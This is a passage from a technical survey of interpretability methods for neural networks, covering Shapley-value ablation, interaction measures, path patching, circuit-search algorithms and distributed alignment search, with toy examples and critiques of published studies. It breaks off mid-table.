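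Sampling 1,000 orders gave a different ranking, with neuron 0 first. It also gave a large negative value to the input from neuron −4 to neuron 0, which had seemed harmless. Activity in neuron 0 makes the player do nothing. The input from neuron −4 excites neuron 0, and neuron 0's self-connection suppresses it. Removing only the self-connection makes the player freeze, but removing the input as well restores normal play.

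With normal play scored as 1 and freezing as 0, the score is 1 with both connections, with neither, or with only the self-connection, and 0 with only the input. If these were the only two components, the self-connection would have a Shapley value of 1/2 and the input −1/2, matching the signs the researchers found. This is also a real example of the blocking circuit from the previous section, in which removing more components restores the behavior.

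### From image filters to language model experts

Ghorbani and Zou computed Shapley values for all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. A filter is a unit that responds to one visual pattern anywhere in the image. They removed a filter by setting its output to its average. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy.

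They also looked for filters that matter for one kind of object, such as zebras. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values damaged recognition of that object more than removing those with the largest single-ablation effects. A likely reason is that Shapley values give credit to filters that can replace one another, so removing the top-ranked filters together is more likely to remove the replacements too.

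Shapley values can also be computed for scores other than overall accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou computed them for a SqueezeNet model's accuracy on a demographically balanced set of faces. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised the model's accuracy at classifying the gender of Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. In Inception-v3, removing 16 filters that helped an attacker fool the network cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on normal images fell from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knew which filters were missing could still design a new attack.

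Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout applied to its filters. Its Shapley values were closer to zero than the first network's, and removing important filters harmed it less. They suggest that dropout made the filters more redundant. Filters that duplicate one another would have small values, but so would filters that do nothing, and the network could also lose almost half of its lowest-valued filters without much damage. Even with dropout, removing the top 30 filters destroyed the network's performance.

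*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to outputs with many dimensions. The formula stays the same, but v(C) becomes a whole image or a list of scores, and the subtraction and averaging are done number by number. A component's value is then a map of its contributions, which the researchers call a Shapley mode.

They applied this version to a face-generating network with 1,987 filters and grouped the filters by their maps. Removing a group that contributed to brown hair made the people blond, and removing one for blond hair made them brunette. Removing the filters for teeth produced smiles with closed lips, and removing those for eyes and teeth produced dark patches around the eyes. Other filters can substitute for the hair filters if the network only has to generate a plausible face, but not if it has to generate a particular one.

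Dixit and colleagues computed ordinary Shapley values for the 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers of eight experts. They used 1,000 orderings of the experts, which took almost nine days on one GPU. Removing the dominant expert, which was in the first layer, lowered accuracy by 16% from an average of 87.8%, whereas removing the other seven experts in that layer had little effect. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems that the model solved about 65% of the time, removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14%. Removing a single top expert lowered it by a similar amount, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero.

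Dixit and colleagues say the small loss from removing 70 experts may indicate redundancy. It could equally mean that those experts contribute little to begin with. They point out that individual contributions can't show whether two units overlap.

The same applies to their proposed index of how evenly a network spreads its work, the entropy of the squared contributions divided by the maximum possible entropy. In the toy circuit, this index equals 1, its maximum, for OR, AND and ADDER alike.

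### Adding interactions

To recover what the Shapley value averages away, Kaufman and colleagues compare two components as a unit with each of them alone. They calculate three Shapley values: one for A and B fused into a single component, one for A in a network without B, and one for B in a network without A. The interaction is the first minus the other two. This is equivalent to the Shapley interaction index, which averages

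v(C with A and B) − v(C with A) − v(C with B) + v(C)

over the coalitions C of other components. In the toy circuit there are no other components, so the index is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 in the OR case, 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 in the AND case and 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 in the ADDER case. It separates the three circuits that the Shapley value cannot tell apart.

These signs are the opposite of those for the interaction between losses in the previous section, because here components are restored and there they are removed. Confusing the two conventions reverses the conclusion. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablates attention heads and a set of MLP units, which it calls anchors, in language models trained for medicine. It subtracts the sum of the separate effects from the joint effect, and labels a positive result synergy and a negative one redundancy. By that rule, the OR circuit would be synergistic (1 −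 0 = +1) and the AND circuit redundant (1 − 2 = −1). The paper's clearest result is −1.806 for AlphaMed-8B, which it interprets as pronounced redundancy between heads and anchors. In the toy circuit, however, a joint loss smaller than the sum of the separate losses is a sign that the components depend on each other.

The sign of an interaction does not identify its mechanism, even with the right convention. ASE and ASH have a negative interaction for three of the four attractants, which would normally suggest overlap. Kaufman and colleagues instead conclude that they suppress each other, because ASE helps the worm approach and ASH helps it flee. In the Space Invaders network, the strongest positive interaction is between the self-connection and the input from neuron −4. Fakhar and Hilgetag call this net synergy, although the two do not jointly produce anything, and the self-connection is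 useful only because it cancels the input.

### Three-way XOR

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar and colleagues use a circuit called three-way XOR as their example of pairwise scores missing or halving a joint effect. Its three inputs are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. They remove an input by replacing it with a random value.

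If any input is random, the output is 1 half the time, whatever the others are. The average output is therefore 1/2 for every coalition except the full one, where it equals the correct answer, 0 or 1. All single and pairwise terms of the Möbius expansion are zero, and the term for all three inputs is +1/2 or −1/2.

Indices that report only the pairwise term, such as the Shapley–Taylor index, are zero for every pair, so they miss the effect. The Shapley interaction index also includes larger groups. For a given pair, the difference is 0 when the third input is absent and ±1/2 when it is present. The two cases have equal weight, so the average is ±1/4. The sign depends only on the correct answer, so users who read a positive index as synergy and a negative one as redundancy would call the same circuit synergistic when the answer is 1 and redundant when it is 0.

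Aghilar and colleagues conclude that a single number per pair cannot represent unique, redundant and synergistic contributions together. They claim an exact failure only for one kind of circuit. The pairwise indices also fail because they measure interactions between only two inputs at a time. The Möbius term for all three inputs is a single number too, and it detects the effect.

### The smallest, largest and standalone gain

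Their alternative gives each component three numbers, based on its gain, which is how much adding it to a coalition reduces the network's error. The calculation uses the smallest gain over all coalitions, the largest gain, and the standalone gain from adding the component when all the others are absent:

- **Unique contribution:** U = smallest gain
- **Redundant contribution:** R = standalone gain − smallest gain
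- **Synergistic contribution:** S = largest gain − standalone gain

The three always add up to the largest gain. (This R is a different quantity from the redundancy of Tononi and colleagues.) In the XOR example, the error is 1/2 until all three inputs are present and 0 afterward. The smallest and standalone gains are 0 and the largest is 1/2, so each input has the profile (0, 0, 1/2). The toy circuit gives equally clear results, with 1 minus the output as the error:

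| Case | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The profile still doesn't count pathways, because a component has the profile (0, 1, 0) whether it has one copy or twenty. A more serious problem is that it can also miss redundancy between pathways with several components. Suppose A and B together produce the output, and so do C and D. These are two complete, non-overlapping pathways, but no component does anything alone. Each component's standalone and smallest gains are 0 and its largest gain is 1, so its profile is (0, 0, 1), the same as in a single AND circuit. R can detect only alternatives that work without help from the other components in the test.

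Aghilar and colleagues also score pairs by comparing, for each coalition of other components, the gain from adding both members of the pair with the sum of the gains from adding each alone. The largest excess over all coalitions is the pair's synergy, and the largest shortfall is its redundancy. In the example with two pathways, A and C have a redundancy of 1 because, when B and D are present, each adds nothing if the other is already there. The pair scores therefore show the alternatives that the profile misses. A pair can score high on both measures because the excess and the shortfall can occur in different coalitions.

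In a test on artificial data with known answers, the researchers trained small networks on eight inputs, which included one redundant pair, one synergistic pair, one input with a unique contribution and one synergistic group of three. The estimates' correlation with the true values was 0.98 for unique contributions and 0.91 for pairwise synergy, but only 0.19 for the redundancy of single inputs and 0.26 for the redundancy of pairs.

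### Ten heads over 1,024 coalitions

Aghilar and colleagues then applied the method to ten heads of the IOI circuit. Ten heads form only 1,024 coalitions, so they could test every one. This took about 21 minutes on one CPU for five sets of 30 prompts. They replaced each absent head's output with its average on sentences with three different names, and measured gains in the logit difference.

| Head | Class | U | R | S | Standalone gain |
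|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 | −0.052 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 | 0.153 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 | −0.235 |
| L7H3 | S-inhibition | 0.135 | 0.087 | 0.430 | 0.222 |
| L7H9 | S-inhibition | 0.366 | 0.091 | 0.673 | 0.457 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 | 0.467 |
| L8H10 | S-inhibition | 0.274 | 0.148 | 0.848 | 0.422 |
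| L5H5 | Induction | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 | 0.369 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.796 | 0.320 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 | −0.020 |

L9H9 has a standalone gain near zero, even though denoising it raised the logit difference by 2.575 in the experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues. The results differ because denoising inserts the output that L9H9 has on a clean prompt, which already reflects the S-inhibition heads. In a coalition, the head recomputes its output, and without the S-inhibition heads it has much less information about which name to copy, so its contribution appears only as synergy.

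L9H6 has by far the highest redundancy in the table, 1.368, but it never adds more than 0.191 to any coalition, so the 1.368 can't all be useful work it shares with other heads. R is large because it also includes harm, and adding L9H6 to some coalition lowers the logit difference by 1.214. Perhaps later heads respond to its output by suppressing the name. Aghilar and colleagues attribute the negative U to backup name mover behavior, although they and Wang and colleagues both class L9H6 as a name mover in their papers.

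They repeated the analysis with 26 heads. Testing all 67 million coalitions at the same speed would take more than two years, so these values are very unlikely to come from a complete count. An incomplete count can overestimate U but not underestimate it. The negative name movers had the highest redundancy, with 3.068 for L10H7 and 2.701 for L11H10. None of the heads labeled as backups exceeded 0.188. The negative name movers help when the rest of the circuit is missing and do harm when it is present. R counts this change of sign as redundancy, so using it to search for backups would turn up the wrong heads.

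The pair scores, averaged by class, are more informative:

| Pairs | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
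| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

In the ten-head table, pairs of name movers and pairs of S-inhibition heads both have more synergy than redundancy, although the caption describes pairs within a class as dominated by redundancy. Elsewhere the paper correctly describes the S-inhibition pairs as mildly synergistic. With 26 heads, redundancy is higher than synergy in both classes, but only by 0.033 and 0.010. Neither analysis is good evidence that heads in the same class are interchangeable.

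In the ten-head test, duplicate-token and induction heads look like pure substitutes, with a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy, but that result comes from a single pair, L3H0 and L5H5. Over the twelve such pairs in the larger test, synergy is almost as high as redundancy. Wang and colleagues removed whole classes from the isolated circuit and found that both classes were necessary. The results are compatible if individual heads overlap but neither class as a whole can replace the other.

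Induction and S-inhibition heads have high synergy and almost no redundancy in both tests, in line with the chain that joint ablation suggested.

### Partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition also looks for unique, redundant and synergistic parts, but it starts from mutual information instead of ablation. For two components and an output O, Timme, Alford and colleagues (2012), in *Multivariate information measures*, give three equations:

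MI(A,B;O) = unique(A) + unique(B) + redundant + synergistic

MI(A;O) = unique(A) + redundant

MI(B;O) = unique(B) + redundant

The data determine the three quantities on the left, but the right side has four unknowns. Subtracting the last two equations from the first leaves only synergy minus redundancy. The measure of Tononi and colleagues is limited because it also captures only this difference. Separating synergy from redundancy requires a definition of redundancy, and researchers have not agreed on one.

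A common measure of the redundancy between A and B is the smaller of MI(A;O) and MI(B;O). Suppose A and B are independent coin flips and the output O contains both results. Each coin provides 1 bit about O, so the redundancy is 1 bit by this definition, even though the coins share no information. The measure compares only the amounts of information that two components provide, and that information may be about different things. The number of terms in a partial information decomposition also grows quickly, from four for two components to 18 for three and 166 for four.

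Another problem is that observation without intervention may not distinguish the circuits. Suppose A and B in the toy circuit are both active on half of the prompts and both inactive on the rest. The OR, AND and ADDER circuits then all output 1 when A and B are active and 0 when they are not. The decomposition therefore gives 1 bit of pure redundancy for each, although the AND circuit fails if either component is missing. Only an intervention that makes A and B differ can distinguish the three circuits.

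For this reason, Abel Jansma, in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, decomposes the effects of interventions. The causal power of a component is the largest change in the average output that a researcher can cause by setting it, and the redundancy of two components is the smaller of their causal powers. The average depends on how often the other component is active. In the toy circuit, the redundant part is:

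| Case | Other component never active | Active half the time | Always active |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The remainder, up to a total of 1, is synergy. If the other component is active half the time, the three circuits are again indistinguishable. By this definition, the ADDER is always half redundant and half synergistic, whereas Aghilar and colleagues' profile classifies each component's contribution as entirely unique. Both methods intervene on the same circuit, so the results differ only because of how redundancy is defined.

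Jansma also applied the method to words, using a language model that scores how positive a sentence is. After "this movie is", the words "horribly bad" had a largely redundant effect and "not bad" had a synergistic one, while the effect of "really bad" came from "bad" alone.

Some studies use the observational decomposition to rank attention heads and then test the ranking by intervening. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) scores each head by its average synergy with all other heads minus its average redundancy with them. A head high in both can therefore score the same as a head with neither. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* added noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of heads and found that this harmed performance much more than disturbing random heads or the most redundant ones.

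Disturbing the redundant heads all at once had little effect, which the study attributes to the robustness that redundancy provides. But if those heads were substitutes for one another, disturbing them together should have removed that robustness. Either their substitutes lie outside the group, or the heads carry similar information that the model hardly uses. Disturbing the heads one at a time and then together would help distinguish these explanations, since only substitutes within the group would make the joint damage much larger than the sum of the separate effects.

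## Path patching and the search for complete circuits

The scores described so far mostly measure whole components. But an attention head adds its output to the residual stream, where every later component can read it, so the head may improve task performance through one component and reduce it through another. Path patching measures the effect of one such connection at a time.

### Following one connection

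Wang and colleagues introduced the method to trace the IOI circuit backward from the logits. One of their tests asks whether the S-inhibition head L8H6 affects the name movers' queries, which determine where those heads attend. It uses an IOI sentence and a copy with three unrelated names:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save all activations.
2. Run the IOI sentence again, but replace L8H6's output with its output on the three-name sentence. Freeze every other attention head at its original output, and let the MLPs and normalization steps respond.
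3. Record the queries that the name movers would compute in this run.
4. Run the IOI sentence once more, changing only the name movers' queries to the recorded ones. Everything after them responds normally.
5. Read off the logit difference and compare it with that of the intact model.

Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks every route from L8H6 to the name movers that passes through another head, so only the direct connection carries the change.

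Patching this connection substantially lowered the logit difference for four heads, which Wang and colleagues classified as S-inhibition heads. When they patched all four connections at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Patching all of L8H6 also shows that the head matters, but it mixes the head's effect through this connection with others, such as its influence on the negative name movers.

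Separate paths from the same head can have effects of opposite sign. The duplicate-token heads L0H1 and L3H0 improve task performance through the values of the S-inhibition heads and reduce it through the keys of those heads. Patching a whole head measures only the net effect, which could be close to zero if two strong paths canceled.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single connections to any set of paths from input to output. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to the stream:

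output = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

The input x appears four times, once for each path: around both layers, through f₀ only, through f₁ only, and through both. To test the claim that f₁ makes no use of f₀'s output, the researcher takes x′ from another prompt and inserts it at the end of the last path only:

x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x′))

If the output stays the same, the claim holds for those prompts. Patching f₀ as a component would also have changed the second term. Patching individual paths is more precise, but there are many more paths than components. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP or around it. That makes 26 options per layer and about 10¹⁷ paths, even without counting token positions.

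Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a set of paths by the proportion of an effect it explains. They feed the real prompt to the chosen paths and another prompt to the rest, measure how much the output changes, and compare that with the change when none of the paths under study gets the real prompt. They tested this on induction heads in a small model with two attention layers. In the standard account, an induction head reads the current token directly and learns about earlier tokens through one previous-token head. Those paths explained 28.2% of the heads' effect. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised this to 48.6%, and allowing matches over three tokens raised it to 55.2%. One induction head also copied words that tend to recur, regardless of what came before them, and including the paths for that behavior raised the figure to 73.5%. Information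 about the same token was reaching the induction heads by several paths.

A set of paths can score highly without including every route. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical voters. With five voters, any three explain the output perfectly, and the score does not reveal the other two. Ten different sets of three pass the test, and any two of them share at least one voter.

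### Faithful, complete and sparse

A circuit is a subset of a model's connections, and automated methods search for circuits connection by connection. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately. Researchers judge a circuit by three criteria.

A circuit is faithful if it gives the same output as the full model when everything outside it is ablated. It is sparse if it contains a small share of the connections, and complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. Wang and colleagues test completeness by removing the same parts from the circuit and the full model and checking that the two still behave alike. On faithfulness alone, a simplified IOI circuit without backup or negative name movers beat their own 26-head circuit. It came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while theirs was 0.46 away. But the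 simplified circuit did much worse than the model once they removed a class of heads from both.

Chen and colleagues use a simpler test, in which a circuit is complete if removing it from the model destroys the behavior. By this definition, a faithful circuit is a sufficient set of connections and a complete one is a cut set. The smallest circuits that pass each test differ for the three gates:

| Case | Smallest faithful circuit | Smallest complete circuit |
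|---|---|---|
| OR | A or B | A and B |
| AND | A and B | A or B |
| ADDER | A and B | A and B |

The simpler test is also weaker. In the AND case, it classifies A alone as complete, even though A can't produce the output by itself and would fail Wang and colleagues' test.

### How a search loses a branch

ACDC, a widely used search method from 2023, starts at the output and works backward. It tests each connection by replacing its activation with the one from the corrupted prompt. It then measures how much the model's output probabilities change, usually with KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection.

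In the OR circuit, cutting A first changes nothing, so ACDC discards A. Cutting B next changes the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps B. A search that began with B would have kept A instead. Either circuit is faithful and as small as possible, but gives no sign that the model has another branch.

Two other search methods fail differently on the OR circuit. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection while all the others are intact. These estimates are zero for both branches, so EAP finds neither. Edge Pruning trains an adjustable switch for every connection, with a reward for matching the model's output and a penalty for keeping connections. One branch is enough to match the output, so keeping the second only adds to the penalty. Which branch is kept depends on the switches' starting values.

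All three methods normally use noising. Chen and colleagues prove that noising recovers every AND and ADDER connection but not complete OR gates, while denoising recovers every OR and ADDER connection but not complete AND gates. They therefore run both searches and classify a connection as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

This rule suits EAP better than ACDC. With noising, ACDC keeps one branch of an OR gate, and with denoising it keeps both. The rule then labels the branch found in both results ADDER and only the other branch OR.

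Chen and colleagues checked the labels on the IOI task by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing a second AND connection added little damage. Removing one OR connection did little damage, and removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. The OR result was partly guaranteed because the noising search rejects connections whose removal has little effect, so the comparison between one and two removals is better evidence for the labels.

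### Does combining the searches help?

The combined circuits were more complete. Chen and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, at sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections, on IOI, the greater-than task and a grammatical agreement task. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing one found by noising, and the gap was largest for EAP.

They also ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. On IOI, combining the searches reduced the average disagreement by these amounts:

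| Connections in circuit | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

If noising picks one branch of each OR gate at random, including both branches should have this effect. But the figures are only reductions, so they don't show how much disagreement remains or whether OR gates account for most of it. Combined circuits were about as faithful overall as noising circuits, and Chen and colleagues admit that this makes the practical advantage of combined circuits hard to demonstrate.

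The labels also depend on how strict the two searches are. Chen and colleagues fixed the noising circuit at 100 connections and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. When the denoising circuit was too small, it missed ADDER connections, which then counted as AND, and when it was too large, ADDER connections counted as OR. The threshold for each test can also change a label. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising the name mover L9H9 changed the logit difference by 0.294, while denoising it changed the difference by 2.575. With a threshold of 0.2 in both tests, this head would pass both and count as ADDER, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would pass only denoising and count as OR.

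Chen and colleagues get the fewest misclassifications when the two circuits are about equal in size, so they match the sizes approximately. But if the sizes were exactly equal, the number of connections found only by noising would equal the number found only by denoising. The procedure would then yield equal numbers of AND and OR connections for any network.

The measured proportions are therefore weak evidence about GPT-2 itself, and they vary with the search method. ACDC finds nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. EAP and Edge Pruning find far fewer OR connections, because both methods favor connections with large individual effects. Edge Pruning also finds few AND connections, so most of its circuit is ADDER. ADDER gates contribute the most to the output under all three methods.

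In the IOI circuit found by ACDC, AND gates usually combine inputs from heads with different functions. An induction head, for example, needs input from both duplicate-token and previous-token heads. OR gates usually connect nearby layers, and their inputs mostly come from heads of a single class. The three name movers reach the output through an ADDER gate, which agrees with the nearly additive losses that Gong and colleagues measured after removing these heads.

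### Counting every circuit in a small network

A search returns one circuit at a time. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) instead uses networks small enough to check every circuit. Its main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

They found 85 circuits that reproduce XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each one as a series of logic gates by dividing every neuron's activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. Often more than one division works. If a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both of its inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are, a dividing line at 0.3 makes it an OR gate and one at 0.7 makes it an AND gate. The circuits had 45,543 interpretations consistent with their activations, an average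 of 535.8 each.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithms' intermediate steps would. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm fit rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are underestimates, because they include only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

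Few of these can be separate pathways. The count includes circuits that differ only by a connection the task doesn't need. A network with one neuron in each hidden layer can't compute XOR with a standard activation function such as ReLU, so every valid circuit in the main example needs at least three of the six hidden neurons. Therefore, at most two of the 85 circuits can have entirely separate hidden neurons. The 535.8 interpretations per circuit aren't separate pathways either, since they describe the same neurons and connections.

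Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. If its purpose is to predict or control a network, several explanations may work equally well. But researchers who count pathways need to recognize when two explanations describe the same circuit, or they will count it twice.

### Looking for alternatives in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, look directly for alternative circuits. They find one circuit with a method similar to Edge Pruning, then search again with a penalty for reusing its connections. They set everything outside the circuit to zero. A circuit gets an IOI sentence right if it gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one, so guessing scores 50%.

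Two of the circuits, A and B, scored 100%. A has 1,158 connections and B has 1,289, but they share only 96, which is 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. The same search found pairs for other standard tasks that share between 5.1% and 11% of their connections.

Removing A from the full model lowers accuracy to 46.2%, although 1,193 of B's connections are still there, so A and B are not two branches of a simple OR. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or B works only when the rest of the model is inactive. The search favors such pairs because it rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task. Such a circuit is a cut set, which must overlap with every sufficient set unless removing further connections can restore the behavior. A and B were therefore unlikely to be completely separate.

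The drop to 46.2% also needs a comparison, since removing 1,158 other connections might do as much damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes a suitable control of removing other tasks' circuits to see whether removing the task's own circuit does more damage.

In a larger test, Chen, Jin and colleagues ran the search 20 times. The resulting circuits averaged 928.5 connections and together used 7,382 different ones, but only 11 appeared in all of them. Those 11 connections by themselves solve more than 90% of the IOI sentences, and random circuits of this size would almost never share even one connection across 20 runs. The circuits therefore do have a small common core, although the researchers conclude that the searches do not converge on one.

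They reduced this core to a chain of three connections that scores 86.7% on its own: from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. L10H7 is a negative name mover, which works against the correct answer in the intact model. The chain may succeed because it supplies no information to the head's queries and keys, so the head attends to every position equally. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the logit of each name it reads would lower John's more. If this is right, zeroing the rest of the model created a method that the intact model does not use. It would also weaken the claim by Chen, Jin and colleagues that their alternatives, unlike backups, are active during normal operation, because a circuit's performance in isolation doesn't establish what it does in the intact model.

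Removing any one of the three connections from the full model leaves accuracy above 99%, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. Chen, Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that no single connection is indispensable. The sudden drop after the second removal is puzzling, because breaking a chain at one point already stops the signal along it. The connections must therefore also matter through other routes.

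When the researchers banned all three connections, they found no circuit that scored above 80% on IOI as a whole, but they did find good ones after splitting the sentences by the order of the names. However, if "Mary" always comes before "John" in the opening clause, the correct answer is always the first name, so a circuit can succeed without detecting any repetition. Such a circuit may be an alternative only for this easier task.

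Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a proof that alternatives must exist. A network has so many subsets of connections that two must affect the output in nearly the same way. But these two may differ by only a single connection, and the theorem assumes separately that they overlap little. The guarantee also fails with enough prompts, because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The proof counts one connection per head or MLP, or 156 in GPT-2 small. Even if each prompt gave a single output with only two distinguishable values, the guarantee would fail at 156 prompts.

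The paper's simplest experiment supports Chen, Yang and colleagues' account of lost OR branches. Changing only the order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer produced different IOI circuits. The circuits averaged 353 connections, of which 174 appeared in all of them.

### Many circuits or many mechanisms?

One way to tell whether two circuits are different mechanisms is to test each on the inputs used to find the other. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with 75 ACDC circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". In each model, the researchers extracted three circuits for each of four word-frequency bands, from rare to common, and three for a mixture of the bands.

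In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits had nothing to do with word frequency, although the circuits looked specialized. Two circuits from the same frequency band shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for two circuits from different bands.

Connections that appeared in just one condition scored 0% on their own. When the researchers added them to the connections shared by all five conditions, the accuracy gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the condition they came from. The connections shared by all five recovered between 13.7% and 71.4% of the circuits' accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. The connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many equivalent circuits for a single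 mechanism.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, depending on a cue. In six models where ablation had confirmed that copying and recall used different components, the same tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

Successful transfer does not rule out degeneracy, because two different mechanisms that both handle rare and common words would pass the test as easily as one. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that they could swap internal activations between bands without disrupting the task. This strengthens the case that the bands share a mechanism, but it doesn't show that each band has only one route to the answer.

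Larger changes to a task can produce circuits that do not transfer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of the same task, such as IOI with two people and with three. A circuit from one variant explained the model's behavior on the other in fewer than half of the pairs tested. The paper treats failure to transfer in both directions as the strongest evidence for different mechanisms.

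An incomplete circuit could fail in the same way. The paper uses EAP-IG, a gradient-based variant of EAP. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits as small as ACDC's recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy in Pythia models above 160 million parameters. Repeating the comparison with circuits found by both noising and denoising would show whether the failures persist once the missing OR branches are included.

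## Finding several subspaces with distributed alignment search

The methods so far remove or patch whole components, or the connections between them. But a network can spread one piece of information over many neurons or heads, and a single neuron can help to store several pieces. In such cases, no group of whole neurons or heads matches the pathway. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) designed distributed alignment search (DAS) to handle this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

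A layer's activations are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of neurons, and one or more directions at right angles to each other span a subspace. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace that carries the value of one variable, even if each neuron contributes only a little to that subspace.

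### From a hypothesis to a subspace

The search has six steps:

1. Write a causal model, which is a simple program that solves the same task and computes at least one intermediate variable. For IOI, the variable could be whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause.
2. Choose a place in the network, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, and a number of directions, k.
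3. Take two inputs, a base and a source. Run the causal model on the base, but give the variable the value it has on the source. The result is the target output.
4. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the activations at the chosen place, which describes them with new axes. Replace the base's values on k of these axes with the source's values, rotate back, and let the network finish.
5. Adjust the rotation so that the network's output moves closer to the target, and repeat with many pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.
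6. Test the final rotation on new pairs.

For a single direction v of length 1, the swap in step 4 is

new activation = base + (v·source − v·base) v

where v·source is the source activation's value along v. Everything at right angles to v keeps its base value. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, saves computation by learning only the k directions instead of a full rotation. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a variant, Boundless DAS, that also learns k.

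Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the network, after the swap, gives the output that the causal model predicts. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The causal model stores x₁ in a variable P and outputs "true" if P and x₂ are both 1. To test whether h₁ carries P, we can use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Setting P to its source value of 1 makes the causal model output "true". Setting h₁ to its source value gives h₁ + h₂ = 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false".

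Rotating the activations by 20 degrees gives a new axis, y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, which equals x₁ exactly. Swapping y₁ produces the right answer for this pair and for all the others:

| Swapped value | Sum for this pair | Answer for this pair | IIA over all 16 pairs |
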